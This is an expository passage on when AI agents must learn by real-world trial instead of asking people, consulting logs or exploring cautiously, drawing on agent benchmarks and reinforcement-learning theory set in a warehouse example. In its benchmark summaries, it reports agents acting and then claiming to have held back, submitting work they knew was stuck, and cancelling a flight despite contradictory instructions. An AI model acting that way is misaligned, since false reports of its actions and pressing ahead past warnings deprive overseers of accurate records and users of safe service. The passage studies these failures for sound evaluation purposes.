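Even when nobody can answer the agent's exact question, someone may know enough for the agent to do its task without a trial. Suppose the supplier starts packing fish in a new film, and no one knows whether fish in the new film keeps at minus 18. The engineer can still recommend minus 20 if she knows that this is cold enough for any packaging. The agent can then store the fish well without the trial, and gives up only a possible saving on electricity. A developer who wants that saving has to justify the trial by the value of the information.

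Liaw and Plaut study an agent with no mentor that can always abstain safely, for a reward of 0. It can also commit, which means following an existing policy that works in familiar situations but might do unlimited damage elsewhere. They assume the reward for committing changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. Say the warehouse's usual night-time policy earns 0.5 when it is 15 degrees outside, and this reward can change by at most 0.1 per degree. At 17 degrees the policy must earn at least 0.3, so the agent can safely commit and learn something from the result, but at 35 degrees it might earn as little as minus 1.5.

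They prove that an agent which begins by committing, however unfamiliar the situation, can have infinite expected regret from that first step alone. A cautious agent can do much better by committing only when a situation is close enough to familiar ones that any loss would be tolerable. As long as its situations keep coming from the same distribution, its average regret falls towards zero, though here too the bound gets much worse with more dimensions.

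If every situation is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can guarantee this, and the safe choice is to keep abstaining. But some situations have no choice that is known to be safe. A robot facing a burning pan of unknown chemicals, for example, risks harm whether it acts or stands still, and if its owner knows no more than it does, asking would only use up time.

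## Whether a person would have answered in time

In practice, the people an agent could ask may be asleep, may not know the answer, or may know it and forget to mention it. So a critic who says after an accident that the agent "could have asked" is claiming that a whole chain of steps would have worked. The agent would have had to:

1. notice that it lacked a fact;
2. ask a question that the fact would answer;
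3. reach somebody before it had to act;
4. reach somebody who knew;
5. get that person to say it;
6. act on the answer.

Suppose the agent is about to delete the storage volume "old-test", where the payroll department keeps its backups. Using invented numbers, there is a 0.9 chance that somebody in payroll replies in time, a 0.8 chance that this person knows where the backups are, and a 0.6 chance that they mention it if the question is well worded. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The probability that a well-worded question reveals the backups in time is therefore $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 \approx 0.43$.

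The agent also has to ask that question. If it notices the gap with probability 0.8, then asks the right question with probability 0.7, gets an answer in time with probability 0.43, and always uses the answer, the probability that all of this happens is $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.43 = 0.24$.

The necessity test should use the 43% to judge whether asking was a real option, because that figure describes what people could have provided, while the 24% describes the agent's practice. If a developer could defend a trial with the lower figure, the developer of a worse agent would have a better defence, and an agent that never noticed any gap would always be judged to have had no alternative to trying things. But before deployment, a developer who relies on the agent's questions as a safeguard has to use the 24%, because that is how often the safeguard would work.

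Neither figure has to be close to 100% for asking to make sense. In the warehouse example, asking first was worthwhile if the chance of an answer was above about 11%, as long as the engineer admitted when she didn't know.

### Noticing the gap

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested the agent's part of the chain separately. They had people create three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One request to count "quick pit stops", for example, didn't define "quick". The agent could ask a simulated human, which always had the missing fact and supplied it whenever the agent asked about it. This design almost guaranteed that steps 3 to 5 would work.

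The table gives the range across four models. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts passed.

| Tasks | Solved with all information | Solved when the agent had to ask | Share of gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 86% to 91% | 5% to 39% | 14% to 61% |
| Programming | 67% to 85% | 1% to 9% | 24% to 36% |

An agent had to close every gap to pass, so its chance of passing fell with each additional gap. An agent with a 61% chance of closing each of four gaps, independently, would close all four in only 14% of attempts.

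Most of the gaps became visible only after the agent started looking around. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the database gaps when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had only the written request. An agent that asks all its questions before starting will therefore miss many gaps. It can usually read a database or manual first without harming anything, and then it has a better idea of what to ask.

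An agent may also notice a gap and not ask about it. Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures. They found that in 45% of Claude's failures in one category, Claude had recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents know when to stop, using 263 pairs of tasks in isolated test environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task is the same except for a single change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or two records that contradict each other. The agent passes that task by refusing or asking for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right.

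The best of 17 models got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models were right 81% of the time when they needed to act and 59% of the time when they needed to stop. They were no better at stopping when a task would change something than when it only called for a report. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

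Some of the warning signs appeared only in the output of a tool the agent had used. In 74% of the failures to stop in these tasks, the agent had already received the warning and went ahead anyway. Such cases are fairly easy to judge, because the log shows that the warning came before the agent acted.

In 115 runs, about 2.6% of those where the agent should have stopped, it acted and then claimed to have held back. An investigator should therefore establish what the agent did from the record of its actions rather than from its own account.

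Despite these results, agents can learn to ask well. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for well-aimed questions during training. It then asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training in either of the two domains also improved its questions in the other. An agent's failure to notice that it needed to ask comes from how it was built, which is another reason not to count that failure against the option of asking.

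### Asking about the fact that matters

An agent can ask many questions and still miss the important one. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans or assigning nurses to shifts. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. In one task, the operator knows that vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00.

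A solver calculates how much each fact matters. Let $\ell(x;\theta)$ be the loss from plan $x$ in situation $\theta$, where the best plan has a loss of 0 and a plan that nobody can carry out has a loss of 1. If $\theta$ is the situation without the fact and $\theta'$ the situation with it, the fact's value is

$$\Delta = \min_x \max\{\ell(x;\theta),\ \ell(x;\theta')\}.$$

$\Delta$ is the loss an agent still risks if it takes the safest plan without finding out. When $\Delta$ is 0, the same plan is best either way, so asking can't improve the decision.

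By this measure, some facts that sound important have no value. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend. The true price of maltose does change the blend, so the agent should ask about that price. A fact's value can also depend on what the agent has already learned. A 25-minute limit on passengers' rides made no difference when it was the only change to the records, but it did once the other facts were known.

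Tang and colleagues also included look-alikes, which are facts that sound important but don't change the best plan. For example, the requirement that vehicle 2 be back by 10:40 sounds just as important as the deadline for vehicle 1. Before submitting a first plan, three of the four models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the look-alikes. The fourth model asked hardly any questions. When the models had to ask for facts, their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they received all the facts at the start.

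Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and uncovered 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the look-alikes. Tang and colleagues describe the work as ongoing, and they ran each model only once per task, so the small differences between the two kinds of fact may not replicate. Still, the models seem to have had no strong preference for the facts that mattered.

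A long list of questions in a log is weak evidence that the agent seriously tried to find out what it needed to know. The agent might ask about the size, age and format of "old-test" and never ask who else uses it.

The agent could revise its plan up to twice if the operator rejected it. Three models whose first plans had average losses between 0.60 and 0.82 ended up between 0.42 and 0.45, so rejection made up for much of their poor questioning. But when an action is irreversible, the first plan is the one that matters, unless somebody checks it before the agent carries it out.

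### Knowing a fact and saying it

For some of the tasks, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. People often wrote only that the plan was wrong, or gave a hint. A developer who has tested an agent only on simulated users may therefore overestimate how much it will learn from real users.

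The 43% doesn't measure whether people know the relevant facts, because the participants had them on the screen. It also isn't the rate at which well-put questions fail, since it includes replies to wrong plans. The participants were told to answer only questions about a specific object, so under the rules the agent got nothing by asking "Are there any other constraints?" A colleague without that rule might volunteer more, or less if they were in a hurry.

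Follow-up questions can recover some of what people leave out. Suppose the payroll officer doesn't mention the backups at first, and a second question has another 0.6 chance of bringing them up. The chance that asking works then rises from 43% to 60%. More questions can't raise it above 72%, because there is a 28% chance that nobody replies in time or that the person who replies doesn't know.

An agent that is told only "no, not like that" should ask what is wrong before trying another idea. If it keeps proposing variations until nobody objects, it is still learning by trial and error, and the only safeguard is the person's willingness to keep objecting.

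### Early and late answers

An answer can also arrive too late to be useful. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from a task's instructions and gave it to the agent at a chosen point during the task. They did this in more than 6,000 runs, with four models and 84 task versions. The agents couldn't ask for the information themselves. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, for two kinds of task and two kinds of missing information.

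| Missing information | Given at the start | After 10% of the task | After 50% | After 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: the goal | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Tool use: which data to use | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Programming: the goal | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Programming: which data to use | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal helped a great deal early on and not at all near the end. In the programming tasks, even answers that came 90% of the way through were better than no answer, which contradicts the claim in the study's abstract that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

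Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a bound. The value of an answer is at most its value at the start, multiplied by the share of the agent's actions so far that did not depend on the missing fact. This makes more sense for wasted work, where each wrong step adds a bit more to redo, than for irreversible harm, where a single action can make the answer worthless. If deleting "old-test" is the third of 60 actions, an answer that arrives after the fourth is useless, even though nearly all of the work remains.

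For the necessity test, "in time" therefore means before the irreversible step, which the agent can often postpone. If it asks the payroll department about the volume at the start and leaves the deletion until last, the department has 59 actions in which to reply instead of two.

### How often agents stop to ask

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions of simulated office work in which the instructions were deliberately incomplete and the agents were free to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through.

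Chat assistants vary just as widely. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) sent 25 of them simulated requests that lacked crucial information and scored how well they asked for it. The average score was 24%. Twelve of the older models scored below 10%, while four of the newest scored between 62% and 81%. These are rubric scores, so they don't measure how often an assistant asks in ordinary use.

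All of these figures come from tests. In a real deployment, the rate also depends on how the company has set up the agent. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) mentions that OpenTable's customer-service agents pass cases to staff according to thresholds that the company can adjust when it is short of people. An investigator should find out which settings were in force at the time and how often the same agent had asked in similar situations before. A low rate could mean that the agent rarely needed help, that it rarely noticed when it did, or that somebody had told it not to ask.

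### Several agents and one busy person

A person who could have answered an agent's question may have had twenty others waiting. Wang and colleagues analyse agents that share one human and each lack a fact. In every period, an agent can either search the records for its fact or do work that doesn't depend on it, and it can also send the human a question. The human is available in some periods and answers at most one question in each.

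A developer may argue that the agent was still looking for the answer by itself. How good that excuse is depends on how many searches have already failed. Let $p$ be the probability that the answer is in the records, and $\alpha$ the chance that a single search finds it if it is there. The probability that $k$ searches fail is $1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k$, which covers both the case where the answer isn't there and the case where the agent keeps missing it. The probability that $k$ searches fail and the next one succeeds is $p\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$. Dividing gives the chance that the next search succeeds, given $k$ failures:

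$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the first search has a 30% chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't in the records, so the next search's chance falls to 21% after one failure, then to 14%, 8%, 4%, and 2% after five.

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with nothing else to do should search until a certain number of attempts have failed, and then ask. In their example, each period of delay costs 1, the human's time to answer costs 1, a search costs 0.1, and the human is available half the time. The right moment to ask then depends on the cost of interrupting them:

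| Cost of the interruption | When to ask |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | At once |
| 3 | After one failed search |
| 8 | After three failed searches |
| 60 | After six failed searches |

So an agent that has searched six times without asking is behaving as though an interruption cost as much as 60 periods of delay.

Once it has asked, the agent can keep searching while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. Another search is worthwhile as long as

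$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c,$$

where $\eta$ is the cost of the human's answer, $w$ the cost of one period's delay, $a$ the chance that the human is available in any period, and $c$ the cost of a search. A successful search saves the human's time and an average wait of $1/a$ periods. In the example the bracket is equal to 3, so the agent should continue until five searches have failed.

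One might expect an agent with other work to put off its question, since it has something useful to do in the meantime. Wang and colleagues show that it may do better to ask sooner. Suppose the interruption costs 1, the other costs are as before, and one search is enough to show whether the answer is in the records, which has a probability of 0.5. The expected total costs are:

| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first, search if the human is away |
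|---|---|---|
| Nothing else to do | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do loses nothing by searching. An agent with work left has to set that work aside to search, but it can keep working while the human answers. The busy agent loses only slightly more by searching than the idle one, but the chance that the human has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. Agents that ask a person many questions therefore aren't necessarily badly designed.

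The length of the queue can matter more than any of this. Suppose the person has a 50% chance of being free in any given hour and answers one question per free hour, and the agent has to act in four hours. The question at the front of the queue has a 94% chance of being answered in time. That chance falls to 69% with one question ahead of it, 31% with two, and 6% with three, so the fourth agent in line is very unlikely to get an answer in time even though the person is free half the time.

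Which question the human should answer first depends on what else is in the queue. Wang and colleagues give an example in which an agent on an urgent task has a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records, and an agent on a less urgent task has a 10% chance. With only these two, the human should answer the urgent question first. If a third agent joins with a question only the human can answer, the human should start with the less urgent question instead, because the agent on the urgent task will probably find its own answer, leaving the human free for the third. Their proposed policy penalizes each question for the delay it causes the others. In simulations with 48 tasks, its total loss was 12% lower than that of a policy that ignored this delay.

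The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the agent never acts on a guess, but a real-world trial is often a guess that the agent acts on to see what happens. So the model can help a judge decide whether the agent asked at a sensible time, but not whether it was right to stop waiting and try.

### Approval without attention

Many agents ask for permission instead of information, and people can give permission without reading what they are approving. Suppose 1% of an agent's requests would cause serious harm if approved, and its supervisor rejects every harmful request they read properly but approves everything else. If they read 90% of requests properly, an approved request has about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If they read only 10% properly, the chance is about 0.9%, close to the 1% it would be with no review.

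An approval given without reading the request is almost useless as evidence, although it looks the same in the log as a careful one. It doesn't show that the agent tried asking and that asking failed. A supervisor who had read the request might well have stopped the agent.

An investigator can look at how many requests the supervisor received that day, how long each one was, and how quickly the supervisor approved them. A supervisor who gave forty approvals, each two seconds after a page of commands appeared, can't have read much of what they approved. A record with no refusals is harder to interpret, because perhaps no request deserved refusal. The developer can test the supervisor before an accident by occasionally inserting requests that ought to be refused, without connecting them to any real system, and counting how many the supervisor approves.

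Requests often go unread because the agent sends too many. If a supervisor has time to read 20 requests a day and the agent sends 200, at least 180 go unread. If the agent asks only about the 20 actions it can't undo, the supervisor can read every request, provided that the agent can tell which actions those are. Open questions also help, because nobody can answer "Which departments use old-test?" by clicking "yes".

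### What an investigator should establish

Suppose the agent has deleted "old-test" and the payroll backups are gone. To decide whether it could have asked first, the investigator has to work out what would have happened if it had.

Reviewers should first establish who was reachable. Duty rotas help, but a name on a rota doesn't show that the person would have replied. Their response times to similar messages at the same hour, together with the number of questions already waiting for them, are better evidence. The chances are higher if a second person might have known the answer. If two payroll officers each had an independent 43% chance of supplying it, the agent had a 68% chance of getting it from at least one. The second officer adds much less if both were at the same office party.

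The best evidence of what these people knew is documents written before the deletion, such as an email about where the backups go. After the deletion, everyone in the department knows about the backups, and some will honestly believe they always knew.

The investigator then has to state the exact question that would have drawn the fact out, and the agent must have been able to think of it. "Does payroll keep its backups on old-test?" would have worked, but an agent would ask it only if it already suspected the answer. "Who else uses old-test?" is fairer if the agent could see that several departments had access to the volume. The investigator can try this question on people who do similar work elsewhere and haven't heard about the accident. If most of them mention only the application team, even a well-put question would probably have failed in the real case.

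Finally, whether the agent should have waited for a reply depends on how much would have been lost by delaying the work. Suppose the deletion had a 5% chance of destroying something worth 10,000, for an expected loss of 500. A 43% chance of learning the truth first is then worth about 216. If the delay would have lost 80, the agent should have asked and waited. If it would have lost 200, a well-put question was still narrowly worth the wait. But an agent that had noticed the gap and would find the right question only 70% of the time had a 30% chance of an answer, worth about 151. For that agent, a delay that lost 200 wouldn't have been worthwhile, but the trial was still unnecessary because the agent could have asked a better question with the same delay.

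The investigator should also check what the agent would have had to postpone while waiting for an answer. If only the deletion depended on the answer, the agent could have continued with the rest of the job, and the wait may have done almost no harm. But if the disk was going to fill up in twenty minutes and bring down the payroll system, and nobody was due in the office until morning, nobody would have answered in time. The investigator then has to look at the other sources of information, such as a record of which accounts had written to the volume that week.

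## How much real-world trial remains necessary

Some real-world trials are necessary when nobody can answer in time, the simulator leaves out the part that matters, and the log has no record of the action. That doesn't make every additional trial necessary. Suppose the warehouse owner needs 85 nights of trials to choose a temperature but runs 500. Only the first 85 nights were necessary, because their results were enough to make the choice. The necessity test therefore applies to each further trial, with the results of earlier trials counted as an alternative source of information.

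### Filling the gaps in a log

*Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker and Pacchiano, 2022) works out how many real episodes an agent needs when it already has a log. An episode is one run of a task from a fixed starting point. Only new episodes count, and the aim is to use as few as possible to find a near-optimal policy, meaning one whose expected reward is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best.

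Their theory describes each combination of situation and action by $d$ known numbers, and assumes that expected rewards and the probabilities of what happens next depend linearly on those numbers. For a policy $\pi$, let $\phi_{\pi,h}$ be the average description of the situations it meets and the actions it takes at step $h$. The matrix $\Lambda_{\text{off},h}$ measures how well the log covers each kind of description, and $\Lambda$ is what one new episode adds on average, which depends on how the agent explores. After $T$ new episodes, the offline-to-online coefficient is

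$$C_h(T)=\min_{\Lambda}\,\max_{\pi}\,\frac{\phi_{\pi,h}^{\top}\,(\Lambda_{\text{off},h}+T\Lambda)^{-1}\,\phi_{\pi,h}}{\max(V^*-V^{\pi},\ \epsilon)^2}.$$

The numerator is large if the log and the new episodes together contain little information about $\pi$. In the denominator, $V^\pi$ is the policy's expected reward and $V^*$ is the best possible, so a bad policy needs less coverage. A rough estimate is enough to rule it out. The maximum is reached at the policy with the worst coverage for its quality, and the minimum is reached by the exploration that lowers this maximum the most. The number of new episodes needed for step $h$ is the smallest $T$ that brings $C_h(T)$ down to $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ rises with the difficulty of the task and the confidence required.

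This becomes simpler if there is one decision a night and each policy always picks the same temperature. The numerator is then 1 divided by the number of records for that temperature, so each temperature needs $\beta/\max(V^*-V^\pi,\epsilon)^2$ records, counting both old and new. The table uses invented numbers, with $\beta = 4$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$.

| Temperature | Shortfall from the best | Records needed | Records in the log | New nights |
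|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.05 | 400 | 1,000 | 0 |
| −19 | 0 | 400 | 340 | 60 |
| −17 | 0.4 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The owner needs 85 new nights and would need 825 without the log. The log has 600 more records of minus 20 than the owner needs, but the extra records don't reduce the 85, because they are for the wrong temperature.

Nobody knows the shortfalls in advance, so Wagenmaker and Pacchiano's algorithm, FTPEDEL, estimates them in rounds. In each round it collects only the data it still lacks about the remaining policies, drops policies that are clearly worse than the best, and then halves its tolerance. They prove that it needs roughly the number of episodes that the coefficient gives, plus a smaller term for learning how to explore. They also prove that, for logs of any given size, there are problems on which no algorithm can reliably find a near-optimal policy in fewer episodes than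 the coefficient gives.

The two bounds match only if we ignore the length of the task. Their values of $\beta$ differ by a factor of about the fourth power of the number of steps, or 10,000 for a ten-step task. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying where a developer needs new trials than for calculating exactly how many.

### Combining a log with a few trials

A log that isn't sufficient alone may still make most of the trials unnecessary. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano show this with a task that has three states and three actions. The agent moves from the starting state to one of the other two, where it chooses an action and the episode ends. In one, the actions are so similar that finding the best takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ tries of each, but the log already contains those tries. In the other, a few tries of each action would be enough, but the log contains only one of the three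 actions.

For a tolerance of 0.01, ignoring constant factors, an agent that uses only the log can end up about 0.1 short of the best policy, ten times the tolerance. An agent that ignores the log needs about 10,000 episodes. FTPEDEL, which combines the log with new episodes, needs at most about 1,600, all of which is its general allowance for learning how to explore.

A developer who ignores a relevant log and trains an agent from scratch therefore runs some trials only to relearn what the log already contains. Those trials would be hard to defend as technically necessary. FTPEDEL's main change to an earlier trial-only algorithm is to start with the log in memory. Even if the log is useless, FTPEDEL needs essentially no more episodes than the earlier algorithm.

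### Good policies and verifiably good policies

An agent can learn the best policy from a log without anyone being able to tell that it is the best. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano give an example in which the log contains many records of the best action and none of the others, each of which is worse by $3\epsilon$. A pessimistic algorithm picks the right action because it avoids actions the log doesn't cover. But the log would look the same if one of the other actions were better. To guarantee that the chosen action is within $\epsilon$ of the best, an algorithm has to try every other action on the order of $\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ times, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error.

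Suppose the warehouse log covers only minus 20, there are four other settings, and $\epsilon$ is 0.05. Ignoring constants, verification at 95% confidence takes about 1,200 nights at each of the other settings, or 4,800 in total. Each of those nights earns 0.15 less than a night at minus 20, so the owner gives up 720 in reward to confirm the existing policy.

When a critic says after an accident that the logs were enough, this could mean several things:

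- An algorithm would have found a good policy in the logs. This may be true, but if people learned only later that the policy was good, it doesn't show that the developer could have relied on it at the time.
- The logs showed that a particular policy was good enough to use. This requires good coverage of that policy, and of the current policy if the aim was to improve on it.
- The logs showed that no other policy was much better. This requires coverage of every policy that might have been, with the most coverage for the closest rivals. In the theory, it means that the number of new episodes needed is zero.

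The judge has to decide which of these claims the decision depended on. If the owner only wanted to know whether minus 19 was better than minus 20, records of those two settings could make a trial unnecessary, even if nobody had ever tried minus 17. A developer who tried minus 17 to prove that minus 19 was the best setting would need to show the proof was worth having. Such proof can also come from sources other than a trial. If the engineer knows that no warmer setting could save more than 0.05 a night over minus 19, the owner doesn't need to try any of them.

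Sometimes a developer already has a candidate policy, perhaps from a simulator, and wants to check it before using it. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano show that this takes about as many episodes as finding a good policy, but fewer if the candidate is poor. The number of episodes typically grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so rejecting a candidate that falls 0.4 short of the best policy takes roughly a sixteenth as many episodes as checking a good one to within 0.1. A long trial of an obviously failing policy is therefore hard to justify as verification.

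### What the theory leaves out

In this theory, every episode counts the same. The 25 nights at minus 17 might ruin far more fish than the 60 nights at minus 19, but they count as the smaller part of the trial because there are fewer of them. A developer who follows the theory and runs the fewest possible episodes can still cause more harm than a longer trial of safer settings would have.

Like most mathematical work on exploration, the theory also assumes that each episode starts afresh, so it doesn't cover irreversible harm.

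The assumption of linear structure covers any task with a finite list of situations and actions, but without a compact description, each combination of situation and action needs its own number, and $d$ becomes enormous. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano say that FTPEDEL is computationally infeasible for all but the smallest problems, because it has to consider every policy in a very large set. The log also has to describe the system as it is now, so an old compressor or a hidden confounder would invalidate the count.

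### Exploring with a cautious policy in reserve

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that limits harm during the trial instead of the number of episodes. It starts with a cautious policy trained on logged data or in a simulator. This policy has to be safe, but it needn't be very good at the task. The agent explores with a more ambitious policy and switches to the cautious one when the risk gets too high.

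To decide when to hand over, SOOPER gives each harmful event a cost and sets a budget $D$ for the expected total in an episode. Before each action, it checks whether

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^{t}\,Q(s_t,a_t)<D.$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far in the episode. $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is a deliberately high estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later costs count a little less. If the sum is below the budget, the agent takes the proposed action; otherwise, the cautious policy chooses the action.

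Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4, and the agent's world model predicts a further cost of 5. The model's predictions are uncertain for this part of the task, so SOOPER adds a penalty of 2. Ignoring $\gamma$, the total is 11, which exceeds the budget, so the cautious policy takes over. After more episodes, the penalty may fall to 0.5, which lowers the total to 9.5 and lets the agent try the same action. The agent therefore does more real-world trial only as it gathers evidence.

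Between real episodes, the agent practises in its world model. A practice run ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent then receives only a low estimate of what that policy would have earned, so it learns to avoid handovers when it can safely do better. It also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain situations, which encourages it to collect data that will improve the model.

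Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode, and that the agent's average performance approaches that of the best policy that respects the budget. Both proofs assume that the system's behaviour changes smoothly, with known limits, and that the world model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. The cautious policy must also have an expected cost no higher than that of the best permitted policy from every situation, including those it would never reach by itself. A policy that drives safely because it always drives slowly might fail this condition if it can't recover a car that is already skidding.

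The budget limits the expected total cost, so it doesn't rule out any particular accident. If a crash costs 1,000 and nothing else costs anything, a budget of 10 allows a crash in up to 1% of episodes. Over 300 episodes, three crashes could occur without breaking the guarantee. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets and limiting the probability of reaching particular dangerous states as future work.

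In one experiment, SOOPER trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Hitting a tyre incurred a penalty that rose with the car's kinetic energy, and leaving the permitted area was also penalised. The car started with a policy trained in a simulator and learned to earn about twice as much reward as that policy, while its measured penalties stayed within the set limit throughout training. This was repeated five times with different random seeds. In another experiment, the cautious policy was trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the car again improved without exceeding the limit. These are mild tests, but they show that the method can work outside a simulator.

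A good cautious policy can also shorten the trial. In a simulated navigation task, an agent that learned from scratch and used the cautious policy only for handovers had not mastered the task after 200 episodes. It did much better when it also used the cautious policy as the starting point for its own.

### When to stop relying on the log

How much an agent should explore also depends on how long it will use what it learns. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies this in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses from the same actions and each choice affects only the immediate reward. The paper compares pessimistic agents, which score each action by the low end of the plausible range for its average reward, with optimistic agents, which use the high end.

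If the log has no records of one action, the optimistic agent will try it immediately, even if only one round is left and it can't use the result, while the pessimistic agent may never try it, even if a million rounds are left and it is the best action. Pessimism therefore tends to suit short periods and optimism long ones. But if the log covers every action equally, optimism does at least as well by their measures over any period, so a developer who wants to explore should first check how uneven the log is.

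Their algorithm switches between the two by keeping an exploration budget. Let $b$ be a benchmark slightly below the reward that the log guarantees for the safe action, and let $s$ be the difference between them. In round $t$ of $T$, the budget is

$$B(t)=\sum_i n_i(\ell_i-b)+(\ell_{\text{next}}-b)+s\,(n_{\text{safe}}+T-t),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has explored action $i$, $\ell_i$ is the current lower bound on that action's reward, $\ell_{\text{next}}$ is the lower bound for the action it wants to explore next, and $n_{\text{safe}}$ is the number of rounds in which it has played safe. The agent explores if $B(t)$ is positive.

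Suppose the log gives a lower bound of 0.60 a night for the minus 20 setting, and the owner accepts a benchmark of 0.58. A new setting might earn nothing. If the owner will use the result for no more than 30 nights, the budget never becomes positive and the agent never explores. If the owner will use it for a year, the agent can start exploring on the first night and try the new setting for up to 12 nights, even assuming it earns nothing. If the results raise the new setting's lower bound above 0.58, further nights at that setting no longer use up the budget.

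Sentenac and colleagues prove that this agent does nearly as well as a purely pessimistic agent when compared with the logging policy, and nearly as well as a purely optimistic one when compared with the best action. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) extends the idea to actions that share features, so trying one action gives information about similar ones. The paper tests the agent on artificial data with 100 actions and a log that covered only 10 inferior ones. When the agent had 1,000 rounds, it stayed close to the logged actions. When it had 8,000, it explored and eventually learned about as well as an optimistic agent.

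The two budgets differ in when they let the agent explore. The agent of Sentenac and colleagues can explore before it has played the safe rounds meant to offset its losses. In the version by Chandak and colleagues, the agent has to play those rounds first, so in the warehouse example it would play safe for 30 nights before trying anything new. Exploring early gets the answer sooner, but if the owner closes the warehouse after 12 nights of exploration, the loss is never recovered. A developer who justifies early exploration by the long period of use ahead should therefore have good evidence that the system will stay in use.

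Both papers measure only total reward, so good results over a month can offset bad results on one night. This is reasonable for electricity bills but not for injuries. Here too, an owner could benefit from exploration while other people bear the losses.

### Specifying the trial

Before running a trial, a developer should write down what the other sources left unanswered. The question "Is minus 17 safe?" is too broad, because a short trial can't rule out a rare accident. Suppose the simulator's predictions match the engineer's for the middle of the room, but neither source shows what happens to the pallets by the door. The remaining question is how warm the fish by the door gets during one night at minus 17.

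A trial that answers this question needs only one pallet instead of a whole room, and it may not need fish. If a box of gel packs warms up the same way as the fish, the owner can put a thermometer in the box and keep the fish in another room. Reducing the exposure far enough can thus turn a real-world trial into an alternative source. If the trial needs fish, the owner can choose the cheapest, warn the tenant who owns it, and start at minus 17.5.

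*Escaping Offline Pessimism* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) also starts close to familiar conditions. It trains a policy to travel along the boundary of what the log and the simulator cover well, where new data are informative but the risk should still be manageable. During training, the policy earns one reward for approaching a chosen level of uncertainty and another for moving along the boundary. Without the second reward, it tends to stop at one spot and collect the same data repeatedly. The policy doesn't change during the trial, so people can test its behaviour beforehand, but it also won't learn from a near miss, so someone has to be ready to stop it. Roknilamouki and colleagues have demonstrated the method only in a two-dimensional navigation task in which they specified the uncertainty themselves.

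The developer should also decide beforehand when the trial will end. One reason to stop is a warning sign that appears before the harm. For example, the owner might return to the old setting if the fish by the door reaches minus 15, rather than wait to see whether it spoils.

The owner can also stop when the answer is good enough. In the earlier table, 85 new nights are enough to find a setting within 0.1 of the best, and both minus 20 and minus 19 qualify. Finding a setting within 0.05 with the same confidence would take 1,600 records of each of these two, or about 1,800 further nights. Since the two differ by only 0.05 a night, the extra trial is worth running only if the owner will use the result for a very long time.

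The owner also has to allow for checking the results more than once, because a lucky run can make a poor setting look good for a while. If the owner plans to check ten times, they can accept a 0.5% chance of error at each check instead of 5% at a single check. After 100 nights, this widens the one-sided Hoeffding margin from 0.12 to 0.16. The wider margin may lengthen the trial, but it keeps the owner from stopping at the first promising result.

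Finally, the trial needs a maximum length. If the owner still can't tell by then whether minus 17 is better, the warehouse goes back to the old setting. A longer trial would then need a new justification, which should include what the first trial showed and any source that has become available since.

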